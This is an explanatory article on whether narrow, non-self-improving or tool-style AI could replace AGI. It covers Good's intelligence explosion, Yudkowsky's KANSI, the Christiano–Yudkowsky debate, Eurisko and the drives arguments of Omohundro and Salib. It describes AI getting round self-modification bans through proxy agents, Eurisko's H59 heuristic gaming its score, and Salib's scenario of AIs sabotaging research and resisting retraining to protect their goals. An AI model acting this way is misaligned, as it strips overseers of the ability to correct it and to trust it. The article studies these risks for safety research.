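# Limited, non-self-improving AI as an alternative to AGI

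## What "narrow", "general" and "self-improving" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Some researchers and campaigners want them to instead build systems that handle a restricted range of tasks, have little freedom to act, or take no part in making better AI. They expect such systems to deliver much of what people want from AI, such as new drugs and better engineering, while staying under human control. Critics doubt that any system is both limited enough to be safe and capable enough to be worth having, and some add that work on limited systems leads to AGI anyway.

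Versions of the proposal include "tool AI", which informs people but takes no action itself, and the "known-algorithm non-self-improving agent", which may act but does not extensively modify itself. The second term comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Two more terms recur in the debate. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend. Superintelligence is general ability far above the human level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually every task. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not meet this threshold because each is superhuman only in its own domain.

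### Where the terms came from

The term "AGI" comes from a book title. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally called "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for a less controversial title and that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book appeared in 2005. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

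The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "narrow AI" as the opposite of "strong AI". Goertzel thought the pairing clumsy, because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an odd word for the chess computer Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. So "narrow" stayed, and "general" gradually replaced "strong".

The usual test of whether a system is narrow or general is whether its competence at one task extends to others. According to IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a narrow system does well at translation, protein-structure prediction or a game but cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere. The large language models behind today's chatbots fit neither category neatly. They are general-purpose models, trained on broad data and able to perform many kinds of task without necessarily matching people at all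 of them. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, so "narrow" and "general" are best read as ends of a scale.

### Scope, agency and self-improvement

People who ask for "limited" AI may want to restrict its scope, its agency, or its self-improvement. Scope is the range of tasks a system can do. Agency distinguishes an agent, which chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, from a tool, which gives its output to a person. Self-improvement is the system's part in making itself or its successors better. The three are only loosely related, as some familiar kinds of system show.

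| System | Scope | Tool or agent | Part in improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Narrow: one game | Agent, but only on the board | None during play; it may have trained against itself |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow: one scientific task | Tool | None |
| Chatbot with fixed weights | General-purpose | Mostly a tool: people act on its answers | None while it runs |
| Self-driving car | Narrow: driving | Agent on public roads | None while it drives |
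| Coding agent at an AI laboratory | General-purpose | Agent on the company's computers | Writes code for the next model |

(Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. In most products they stay fixed once training ends.)

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) drew a similar picture with finer scales in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They graded systems from 0 to 5 on several dimensions, including generality, autonomy (how far a system works without direction) and efficacy (how much it can change in the world). A Waymo self-driving car got 2 for generality and 4 for both autonomy and efficacy. ChatGPT-3.5 got 3 for generality and 2 for each of the other two. These grades are the researchers' judgements, not test results, but it is hard to dispute that the chatbot is more general than the car and less able to act. The scheme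 has no dimension for self-improvement.

A system's scope also does not determine whether it contributes to self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list neural architecture search, in which a program looks for better network designs, among the weak improvement loops already in use. Such a program does only one job but helps make better AI, whereas a general-purpose assistant that books travel can do many more jobs without helping to improve AI.

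Some of these restrictions are much easier to undo than others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model gets a different profile when someone connects it to new tools. A chatbot given a web browser and permission to run programs becomes an agent without any retraining, but the same tools would not make a protein predictor generally competent. A promise to keep a system "limited" therefore means little unless we know which limit is meant and who can lift it.

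### Four things called self-improvement

"Self-improving" is the most confusing of the three terms because it covers everything from ordinary machine learning to a hypothetical runaway process. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that even the leading companies define it differently, with some counting any contribution by AI to improving models and others counting only AI that does the whole job autonomously. The term covers at least four things that need separate names.

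Learning during training is the most ordinary kind of self-improvement. Nearly every modern AI system improves this way, and self-play is the most striking form. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, used no records of human games. It played itself millions of times and within days beat the versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts. The later AlphaZero worked the same way. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search through possible continuations finds better ones, and training then adjusts the network to imitate what the search found, so the next round starts from a stronger network. Genewein and colleagues count this as a kind of recursive improvement that works through data while the design stays fixed, and they cite AlphaZero as a case where the gains level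 off. The loop makes the system better at playing games but no better at designing game-playing programs.

Self-modification while running means that a system changes its own code, weights or way of reasoning during use. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sort existing methods partly by how long the changes last. A model that revises a draft answer keeps nothing once the task is over. Weight adjustments for a particular user or problem last for a session. Changes to the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model, can accumulate indefinitely, and some agents now edit their own harness. Self-modification doesn't guarantee improvement. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite themselves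 to escape detection but become no more capable.

An AI can help design the next model without modifying itself. The current model writes code, proposes designs or produces training data, and engineers use the results to build a separate successor. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have used models this way for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says AI now writes most of its code. Its co-founder Jack Clark described the stage reached by October 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

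A self-improvement loop is closed when people no longer take part in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark's description of the result, in which each version of Claude builds the next.

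There are many degrees between AI help and a closed loop, and Chen and colleagues distinguish them by who checks each change. At one end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal, such as a suite of software tests, selects the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, approves and applies changes without human review. The survey places nearly all of its papers in the middle category. However, it covers the leading laboratories' practice only through what they publish, so the scarcity of closed loops is weaker evidence about those laboratories than about published research.

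Besides who checks the work, it matters whether the improver itself gets better. Yampolskiy separates weak self-improvement, which tunes performance, from the recursive kind, in which the system becomes better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this distinction and finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the recursive kind. Whether the improver gets better is separate from whether people check the work. AlphaGo Zero trained without a human judging its moves, yet its method of learning never improved. Conversely, in a laboratory where people check the work, each generation of models could speed up work on the next by more than the previous one did.

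Salvaggio (2026) objects in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the meaning of "self" is also unclear. It might be one model, a model with its harness, or a whole company with its staff and data centres. A rule against self-improvement would have to specify which. A ban on learning during training would prohibit almost all modern AI, while a ban on closed loops would still allow today's coding agents. Most of the practical argument is about rules that fall between these two.

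### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The reason anyone worries about self-improvement in particular goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
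3. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* repeats this line. Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition that many retellings omit.

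*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's argument as a claim about feedback in technological development, which could involve many AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers together. The argument does not require a program that rewrites its own code, though popular accounts often describe one. A machine with permanently frozen weights could take part in the feedback by designing its successor, so a ban on self-modification does not by itself prevent the explosion Good described.

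Narrowness does not rule out self-improvement either. Good's machine is general by definition, but the second step of his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A system that excelled at AI research and could do nothing else would also satisfy that step. Whether such a system is possible is an open question, because AI research may require so many abilities that any system that mastered it would no longer be narrow.

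The argument also leaves the speed of improvement unsettled. Let *C* be the capability of the best AI systems, and suppose that they do all the research. If progress is proportional to capability, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, growth is exponential. If progress rises more than proportionally with capability, as in d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², the percentage growth rate keeps rising and *C* reaches infinity in finite time. But if further improvements get harder to find, the equation might be d*C*/d*t* = *k*√*C*, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. Machines design better machines in all three cases, but only the first two look much like an explosion.

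Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear which pattern would hold. Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips, and they would need reliable ways to tell real improvements from changes that only raise test scores. Real systems usually slow down long before they reach a mathematical infinity, but nobody knows at what level AI research would slow down.

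### The questions in dispute

The case for limited AI instead of AGI depends on four questions: whether people can build limited systems that are strong, whether such systems are safe, whether they are useful enough that governments and companies would settle for them, and whether work on them brings AGI closer. A favorable answer to one of these questions does not imply a favorable answer to the others. A protein predictor may be powerful and unable to escape human control, yet useless to a company that wants to automate its office work. It may also be safe itself while the research behind it speeds up the development of unsafe systems.

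The question about AGI needs splitting further, because a narrow system could lead to a general one by several routes.

A narrow system could become general if developers kept adding tasks until it covered most of what people do. How quickly that happens depends on transfer, which is improvement on one task from training on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at the level of generality where skill does not carry over even to closely related domains. A system with so little transfer has to be trained separately for each new task.

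Researchers could use a system's methods elsewhere even if the system itself never changes. AlphaZero's training procedure produced superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, although each trained network could play only one game. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models might improve in a similar way, by using extra computation to produce better answers and then training on those answers. Restricting what a finished system can do doesn't prevent researchers from reusing its methods, because the knowledge is in their heads and papers.

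Developers could also combine many narrow systems to cover a wide range of work that no single one could cover. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the idea that a network of specialised agents could have abilities beyond those of its parts. However, the agents they have in mind are already general, and they note that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because many "specialists" are the same general-purpose model with different instructions. Their argument therefore gives little direct support to the claim that combining truly narrow systems would produce AGI.

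Finally, narrow systems could speed up the research that produces AGI. Programs that search for network designs or help to lay out chips do this directly. DeepMind's AlphaDev did so indirectly, by discovering faster ways to sort data, which made ordinary software more efficient. The dispute is over how much narrow systems speed up the research. A system that is otherwise narrow, passive and unable to change itself gives little reason to worry if it saves AI researchers a few hours a month, but much more if it halves the time to the next model.

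## Arguments about powerful AI that does not modify itself

Yudkowsky's known-algorithm non-self-improving agent (KANSI) has limits on how it may change but hardly any on what it may do. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on Arbital, an online alignment reference for which Yudkowsky wrote, describes a scenario in which a KANSI is the first "pivotal" AI, meaning one powerful enough to change the world's strategic situation. People understand its algorithms, it does not extensively modify itself, and its advantage might come from scale. In the entry's example, the builders run well-structured algorithms akin to deep learning on a computing cluster like Google's or Amazon's. The AI solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

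AlphaFold, a much weaker kind of system than a KANSI, has since achieved part of this example. Arbital classifies a KANSI as a type of AGI, and Yudkowsky expects the design to matter when AGI becomes possible. It is therefore an alternative to an AGI that rewrites itself. Avoiding AGI altogether would also require limiting the system's scope.

### What the restriction buys and what it costs

Arbital names three safety problems that would become much simpler.

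Reflective stability is the problem of whether a system that can inspect and change its own reasoning keeps the goals and safeguards it started with. A system that rewrites itself has to preserve them through every rewrite, while the builders of a system that never rewrites itself have to get the safeguards right only once. If each rewrite independently preserved a safeguard with probability 0.999, the safeguard would survive a thousand rewrites with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

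Ontology identification means finding out what the system's internal concepts refer to. Engineers who want a drug-designing AI to avoid harming patients must know which part of its model of the world stands for patients. If the system later reorganises that model, the instruction may refer to something else.

The third problem is limiting dangerous abilities. Engineers who know what each component does can leave out, say, a detailed model of human psychology, but a self-modifying system might build one.

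Yudkowsky gave the common reason in a comment beneath the article. He argued that if the builders only run known algorithms, or minor variations on them, on a vast amount of hardware, the AI's representations can stay reasonably transparent and people can monitor its thoughts. They do not first have to solve the harder problem of keeping the AI transparent as it improves itself.

This reasoning assumes that the AI's algorithms are known, which is only partly true of today's models. Engineers know exactly how they train a large neural network, but they know much less about the computations that its weights end up performing. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes a trained system's goals as scattered across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet interpret. Yudkowsky, referring to the networks of the time, wrote that training a neural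 network does not change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. Another commenter on Arbital asked about an agent that gradually replaces its initial features with better ones that it finds in the data, and thought that it might reach AGI without "self-modification" in the classic sense. Modern networks learn their features in much this way. A language model with frozen weights does not improve itself while it runs, but it lacks the interpretable internal workings that were supposed to make a KANSI safer.

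An AI that does not modify itself forgoes whatever capability self-improvement would have added, and nobody knows how much that is. Suppose a cautious laboratory has ten times the effective computing power of its nearest rival, and only the rival uses self-improvement. The cautious laboratory stays ahead if self-improvement triples the rival's effective power, but falls behind if it multiplies that power by a hundred. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that the KANSI design is relevant if a rich organisation, perhaps with better algorithms too, can forgo these gains without falling behind a medium-sized one. Arbital lists this uncertainty as one reason why MIRI does not confine its research to KANSI designs.

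### The calculator argument

Builders who intend to make a non-self-improving AI may still not get one. Arbital's argument for this starts from human beings:

1. People cannot rewrite their own brain functions.
2. They do choose actions for their consequences, and their natural way of thinking sometimes serves them badly, as it does in long multiplication.
3. So they built calculators out of the materials around them, and now they do arithmetic in a way that their brains do not.
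4. An AI that cannot edit itself, but can act on its surroundings and would do better by thinking differently, might do something similar.

A company might ask a KANSI to design an enzyme that breaks down plastic. The AI's weights are frozen and it has no access to its own code, but it can run programs and send candidate proteins to a laboratory. Its built-in method takes an hour to judge each candidate, so judging a million candidates would take more than a century on one machine. The AI therefore writes a quick statistical model, trains it on its own earlier judgements and uses it to discard most of the candidates. A human chemist might do the same, and nobody would object. The AI then writes a program that proposes candidates and another that chooses experiments based on the results. After a few weeks, it does little except start these programs and read their output. It has not changed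 its own code, and the engineers who monitor it can still follow all of its reasoning, but most of the design work now happens in software they have never examined.

It is hard to say where a rule should have stopped this. A ban on writing programs would have prevented it but made the agent much less useful. Engineers could supply approved tools and read every new program before it runs, but this works only while the programs are few and short. Arbital expects constant supervision to catch most cases, but not all. It also recommends research on reflective stability, so that builders can narrow the gap between how the AI thinks and how it would prefer to think, which would give it less reason to build a substitute. Work on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction, might also help. Arbital concedes that the understanding of reflective stability is very primitive, so this research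 does not yet provide a safeguard.

The argument applies only to systems that can make things. A protein predictor that takes in a sequence and returns a shape cannot build a calculator. A planner that only answers questions is an intermediate case, since people might build the calculator on its advice. Coding agents easily meet the condition because they are built to write programs.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives a more adversarial version of the argument. Omohundro considered two ways to stop a system from improving itself: an operating-system barrier around its code, and a built-in revulsion against changing that code. He expected a sufficiently intelligent system to look for ways around either one. It might build proxy agents to carry out the forbidden computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its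 own code and make its changes there. Omohundro's system works against a restriction that it has identified as an obstacle. The enzyme designer, by contrast, is only doing its task and does not oppose its builders, so making an AI more cooperative would not be enough to answer the calculator argument.

### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this category in comments on the Arbital article. He sees no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and AI systems designing and building AI. Researchers already use powerful computational tools to develop AI. Christiano expects those tools to improve until human involvement no longer helps, and along the way they might increase or reduce people's understanding of AI systems. The enzyme example partly supports him, since the agent did not modify itself but its builders still lost track of the work.

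He also doubted that the restriction matters once people have solved the control problem. If they can control the AI systems of year *N*, he argued, letting those systems help design the next generation does not make control in year *N* + 1 significantly harder. If an AI designs new AI against its builders' wishes, they have already lost, and the extra AI hardly makes things worse. He made an exception for the case where capability can grow extremely fast, because an unauthorised AI that arises inside a careful project could then become strong enough to threaten the project before anyone stops it.

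Christiano then restated Yudkowsky's worry in a form that made sense to him. AI might become extremely good at designing AI while staying much worse at helping people control it. People would then have to either find a method of control that works on later systems without further help from their designers, or keep to weaker tools and develop AI slowly. He thought the second option would require the world to believe that the situation was extraordinarily dire.

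Yudkowsky accepted that these were the scenarios that worried him. He compared alignment to steering a rocket, which he considered harder than fuelling it. He thought it extremely probable that AI algorithms that create other AI algorithms would be "helping out not at all" with alignment and control. His precedents were Eurisko, an early program that worked partly on itself, and natural selection, which produced human intelligence.

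Christiano was not convinced. He replied that the most likely source of such a gap is that researchers can test by experiment whether a new design is more capable, but may have to ask a person whether it is under control. Human judgement becomes a bottleneck if AI systems are very fast and cheap, and unreliable if their work is far beyond human understanding. People might therefore have a comparative advantage in work on control, but this does not imply that AI contributes nothing to it. If control is just harder than capability, AI assistance speeds up both and leaves people with about the same chance of success as before. He conceded that the problem is materially harder when there are many generations of design, each able to pass a failure on to the next, and harder still when the method of control depends closely on the details of one design.

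A KANSI's main advantage depends on such details. Suppose engineers control the enzyme designer by reading its intermediate reasoning in a format they chose. If it designs a successor that reasons in a format nobody can read, the engineers could control the AI of year *N* but cannot control the AI of year *N* + 1. Christiano's claim holds if the method carries over to the new design, or if the engineers reject successors they cannot read. Rejecting unreadable designs makes sense whether they come from self-modification, another AI or a human team. Yudkowsky comes close to this policy when he describes a KANSI project as giving up improvements by AI that would make important processes very hard to understand. On that reading, "no self-modification" is a rough stand-in for "no changes that people cannot follow", a rule that also covers the enzyme designer's programs.

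Christiano's remark that the builders have already lost fits an open rebellion better than slow drift. Someone who reviews the enzyme designer's programs in the first week can still intervene. Once those programs start producing more programs, the same review may be too difficult for anyone.

### What Eurisko did

In 1976, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began work on Eurisko, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries. It stored the heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so it could apply them to one another and create new ones. The online forum LessWrong calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems. Its most famous success was a fleet design that won the 1981 national tournament of the war game Traveller. A new design won in 1982 under changed rules.

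The record on control supports Yudkowsky. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes H59, a heuristic synthesised by the program, whose score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Whenever another part of the program made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally imposed a partial ban on self-modification by setting aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not change.

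"Not at all" is still too strong even for Eurisko, which did help to keep itself in order as it changed. It once tried to generalise a heuristic by replacing an "and" with an "or" in the test for when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version was judged relevant much more often but was not useful more often. Eurisko detected the mistake, deleted the new rule and wrote several others that would have prevented it. It permanently kept one of these and a variant of another. It could also detect when it was at risk of entering an infinite loop. None of this kept the program to Lenat's purposes in the way his protected code did.

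The evidence suggests that Eurisko was less capable than the phrase "self-improving" implies. It sometimes sped up its own code by replacing one equality test with a faster one, but most such substitutions were useless or introduced errors. Lenat wrote that its attempts to modify its own control code "always resulted in bugs". In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the journalist George Johnson (1984) describes how Lenat left the program running overnight and in the morning read the results, encouraged fruitful conjectures and weeded out mistakes. Lenat divided the credit for the tournament win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko. One contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40% is too high, since Lenat was promoting his software, and regards Eurisko as a tool that Lenat used to win.

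Eurisko is therefore a poor example of a machine that improves quickly but leaves control to people, because it needed Lenat for both. It also could not review an unfamiliar program or explain a fault in plain language, which current models can do. Measurements of what those models contribute to AI research are more relevant to Yudkowsky's claim. Natural selection is an even weaker precedent for his claim than Eurisko, because nobody could ask natural selection for help. Human evolution does illustrate that a process that selects for one thing, in this case reproductive success, can produce agents that care about other things.

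### Would an AI want to improve itself?

The more strongly an AI would resist a restriction on self-improvement, the stronger that restriction has to be. Omohundro argued that nearly every sufficiently powerful AI would want to improve itself, whatever its goal. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The available actions include changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm or a faster way of learning improves everything the system does afterwards, so even a robot that only wants to play chess has a very strong incentive to make such changes.

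He thought changing itself was also dangerous for the system, because a change that subtly altered its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He inferred that such a system would study itself in detail before making changes, state its goals explicitly and protect them. Eventually it would express them as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number based on how desirable it is. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising some utility function. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and never end up better off.

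Omohundro called it hopeless to try to keep such systems from improving themselves and advised designers to make sure that self-improving systems behave well. The abstract of his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) is less absolute, because it defines "drives" as tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, which leaves room for designers to try to prevent self-improvement.

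The benefit and the danger fit into one inequality. Let *V* be the value that the AI expects, by its own standards, if it stays as it is. Let *W* be the value if an improved version keeps its goals, *L* the value if the improved version has other goals, and *p* the probability that the goals survive. Self-improvement is worthwhile for the AI when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *V*.

If *L* is zero and *W* is three times *V*, the AI should go ahead whenever *p* is above one-third. Omohundro's careful self-modeller would try to bring *p* close to 1. Salib gives reasons to think that *p* would often stay low, and he concludes that an AI would "fear" its improved successor much as people fear AI that is smarter than they are. (He uses such words as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

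Salib's example is a paper-clip-making AI, AI1, that considers building or becoming a stronger system, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different task, such as collecting steel, AI2 may dismantle the hardware AI1 runs on. Giving AI2 the same goal is no safer if that goal counts only the clips a system makes itself, because AI2 then has a reason to eliminate AI1 as a rival. Connecting AI2 to AI1's reward signal also fails, in Salib's view, because a trained system may end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. AI1 may have come to value bending metal into clips because bending earned it rewards, while AI2 may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 would then make more clips but still be a failure from AI1's point of view.

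Salib supports this step with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI in a virtual environment to open locked chests. Each chest took one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although only opening chests had ever earned a reward. The experiment is good evidence that a learned goal can differ from the rewarded one, but it does not test whether a system and its improved successor, trained on the same signal, would have goals different enough to make them enemies.

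An AI's response to this danger depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk in doing so, and to align an improved version with its own goals. Of the six possible orders, three lead to immediate and maximal self-improvement, and the other three involve a pause. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment, because most people can follow the argument that a more capable machine might be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

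This prediction is weakest for modest improvements. Faster chips, better data or a new calculator may leave an AI's goals almost unchanged, so *p* is close to 1 and even a small gain is worth having, and many small gains can add up. Salib replies that very large increases in speed might produce new goals, and that an AI that started building its own chip factory would probably attract attention. Neither reply applies to the enzyme designer, whose quick statistical model has no goals. The prediction may also fail for an AI that expects to be switched off, because its *V* is low and a risky improvement may be its best option. Salib observes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones.

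Salib and Omohundro reach opposite conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about the AI.

| Assumption about | Omohundro | Salib |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals | Lasting goals that the system can state clearly and protect | Lasting goals that it learned in training and may be unable to read |
| Its identity over time | Later versions should serve the present version's goals | Irrelevant: what matters is whether the goals survive, in the same system or a new one |
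| Its ability to align a successor | Good, if it studies itself carefully first | Roughly as poor as people's ability to align AI |

Salib tries to leave identity out of his argument but does not fully succeed. Several of his cases involve goals that refer to the system itself, such as maximising the metal that AI1 bends. A separate copy with that goal is a rival. But if AI1 retrains itself in place, the result may still count as AI1, and the metal it bends may still count towards the goal. Whether the goal survives then depends on what "AI1" means in it, which is a question about identity.

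Both arguments also concern an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. Engineers can use a model to help build the next one even if it has no lasting goals and no views about its successors. Salib excludes such tools from his argument, at least narrow ones unaware of their own situation, though he calls them a serious danger.

Even where Salib is right, an AI that avoids self-improvement is not necessarily under control. He suggests that such systems might stop people from building better AI by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware, and he sees this as a possible protection against superintelligence. But the same motive, protecting its current goals, would give a KANSI a reason to resist repairs. If its engineers found a fault in its goals and retrained it, the corrected version would be a misaligned successor by the AI's current standards. Its builders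 need it to accept their changes as well as to avoid modifying itself.

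## Arguments about AI that advises or predicts but does not act

Another way to limit an AI is to have it answer questions and leave every action to people. This restricts its agency but not its scope. Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI" would display its plans instead of carrying them out. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" goes further, because its training is supposed to leave it with no preference about the effects of its answers.

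### The Google Maps model

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the idea while assessing the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). It appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a record of a phone call and emails between him and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky argued that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to an action, its builders can have it report the result instead of acting on it.

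Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example. The user enters a destination, and the program scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. If the user dislikes a road, the program finds a route without it. Karnofsky pictured a far more capable program that worked the same way. A user could enter "become powerful" as the goal and receive a set of instructions.

He thought such a program could appear suddenly without any self-improvement. Computers overtook people at arithmetic almost as soon as programmers wrote down the procedure, and the same might happen with prediction once people understood well enough how to turn data into forecasts.

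Karnofsky explained the distinction more fully in a 2012 essay, part of which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action. If the calculation is a separate step, as Karnofsky believed it was in nearly all existing software, programmers can choose whether the program then explains or acts. IBM's Watson, for example, answered questions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each. Because neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to bring something about, he saw no reason to expect the tool to deceive anyone.

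He also sketched the program in pseudocode, an informal outline of computer code. Suppose a city asks it how to reduce flooding:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes. The rule might count damaged homes and money spent.
2. A loop takes each possible action in turn, such as building a higher river wall.
3. `prediction_function` uses the fixed data to forecast what would happen if the city took that action.
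4. The scoring rule gives the forecast a number.
5. If this is the highest number so far, the program stores it together with the action.
6. When the loop ends, `report` displays the stored action and its expected consequences.

Changing only the last line of this program would make it an agent. Tallinn therefore considered the arrangement unstable. Anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the next action and carries it out. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

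Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. He did not expect many people to attach master programs. Connecting a car to Google Maps in this way, he wrote, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Several companies have since found the idea attractive enough to build self-driving cars, though doing so was difficult.

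### What the pseudocode leaves out

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that four parts of the program were "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they would work. The parts were understanding what the user wants, forecasting consequences, choosing a plan without examining every possibility, and explaining the choice.

The loop over all possible actions is impractical for long plans. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10^20 plans, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. Route planners such as Google Maps do not check every route either. They use shortcuts, such as guiding the search by an estimate of the remaining distance. Some shortcuts guarantee only that the route is, say, at most 50% longer than the best one, so the route the user sees depends on the search method as well as the request. A city's flood problem would have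 a vast number of adequate plans, and the search method would determine which of them the city sees.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that a good planner also needs to invent new methods. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the problem and writing software that searches in a way no human brain does. They could not have done it by thinking harder about individual cubes. On this argument, to give better answers than people have found, an AI must be able to do original computer science and write its own code.

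This is the calculator argument applied to a system that only gives advice. It undermines the idea that the tool is a fixed, well-understood procedure that people merely run on faster hardware. It does not show that the tool must act on the outside world, since a program can write and run other programs on a sealed computer.

Even a tool that understands the request and plans well may give a harmful answer. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the prediction was accurate. A program that chooses answers for their accuracy would score this one highly. If it chose answers for their results instead, it might tell the patient something false that led him to act in a way it scored highly.

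A contributor to *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* argued that only an agent-like design would choose its wording to make its answer come true. A tool recommending a treatment would tend to choose the best one in one step and the clearest way to describe it in another. The contributor admitted that each such detail added to the description of a tool made it less certain that most powerful AIs would fit it.

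Human checking is the remaining safeguard, and it works well for some questions. Anybody with a computer can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took years. Other answers are much harder to check. The full explanation for a chess move recommended by Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. In Yudkowsky's example, a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and people cannot even confirm that the protein would fold as claimed. Requiring the tool to give understandable plans creates another problem, because the tool would then select explanations for their effect on the reader.

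The reader of a plan also sees only what the summary includes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may omit the downside that matters most to people. Gwern adds that users check less as they come to trust a tool. A city engineer who has found nothing wrong in 200 flood plans is unlikely to read the next one as closely as the first.

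Language models have since changed this argument in two ways. First, they understand ordinary requests and explain themselves fluently, so two of Yudkowsky's four components look much less magical than they did in 2012. Second, they gained these abilities by learning from enormous amounts of text, rather than from an algorithm for intelligence that their builders wrote down. In 2011, Karnofsky found it hard to imagine trial and error producing AGI, and he noted that the best chess programs came from people working out the right method. AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone. Language models also have no separate `report` line for a programmer to inspect. The same network works out the answer and words it, so the safeguard of keeping the two apart is not available by default.

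Karnofsky later wrote that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful tool AI would be, and he saw no clear way to resolve the disagreement. He still thought that building tools resembled ordinary software development and was probably safer and quicker than building agents designed around a theory of safe goals. Yudkowsky maintained that building a tool would take much the same expertise as building an agent. For example, the builders would have to identify the user inside the AI's model of the world before they could tell the AI to inform that user.

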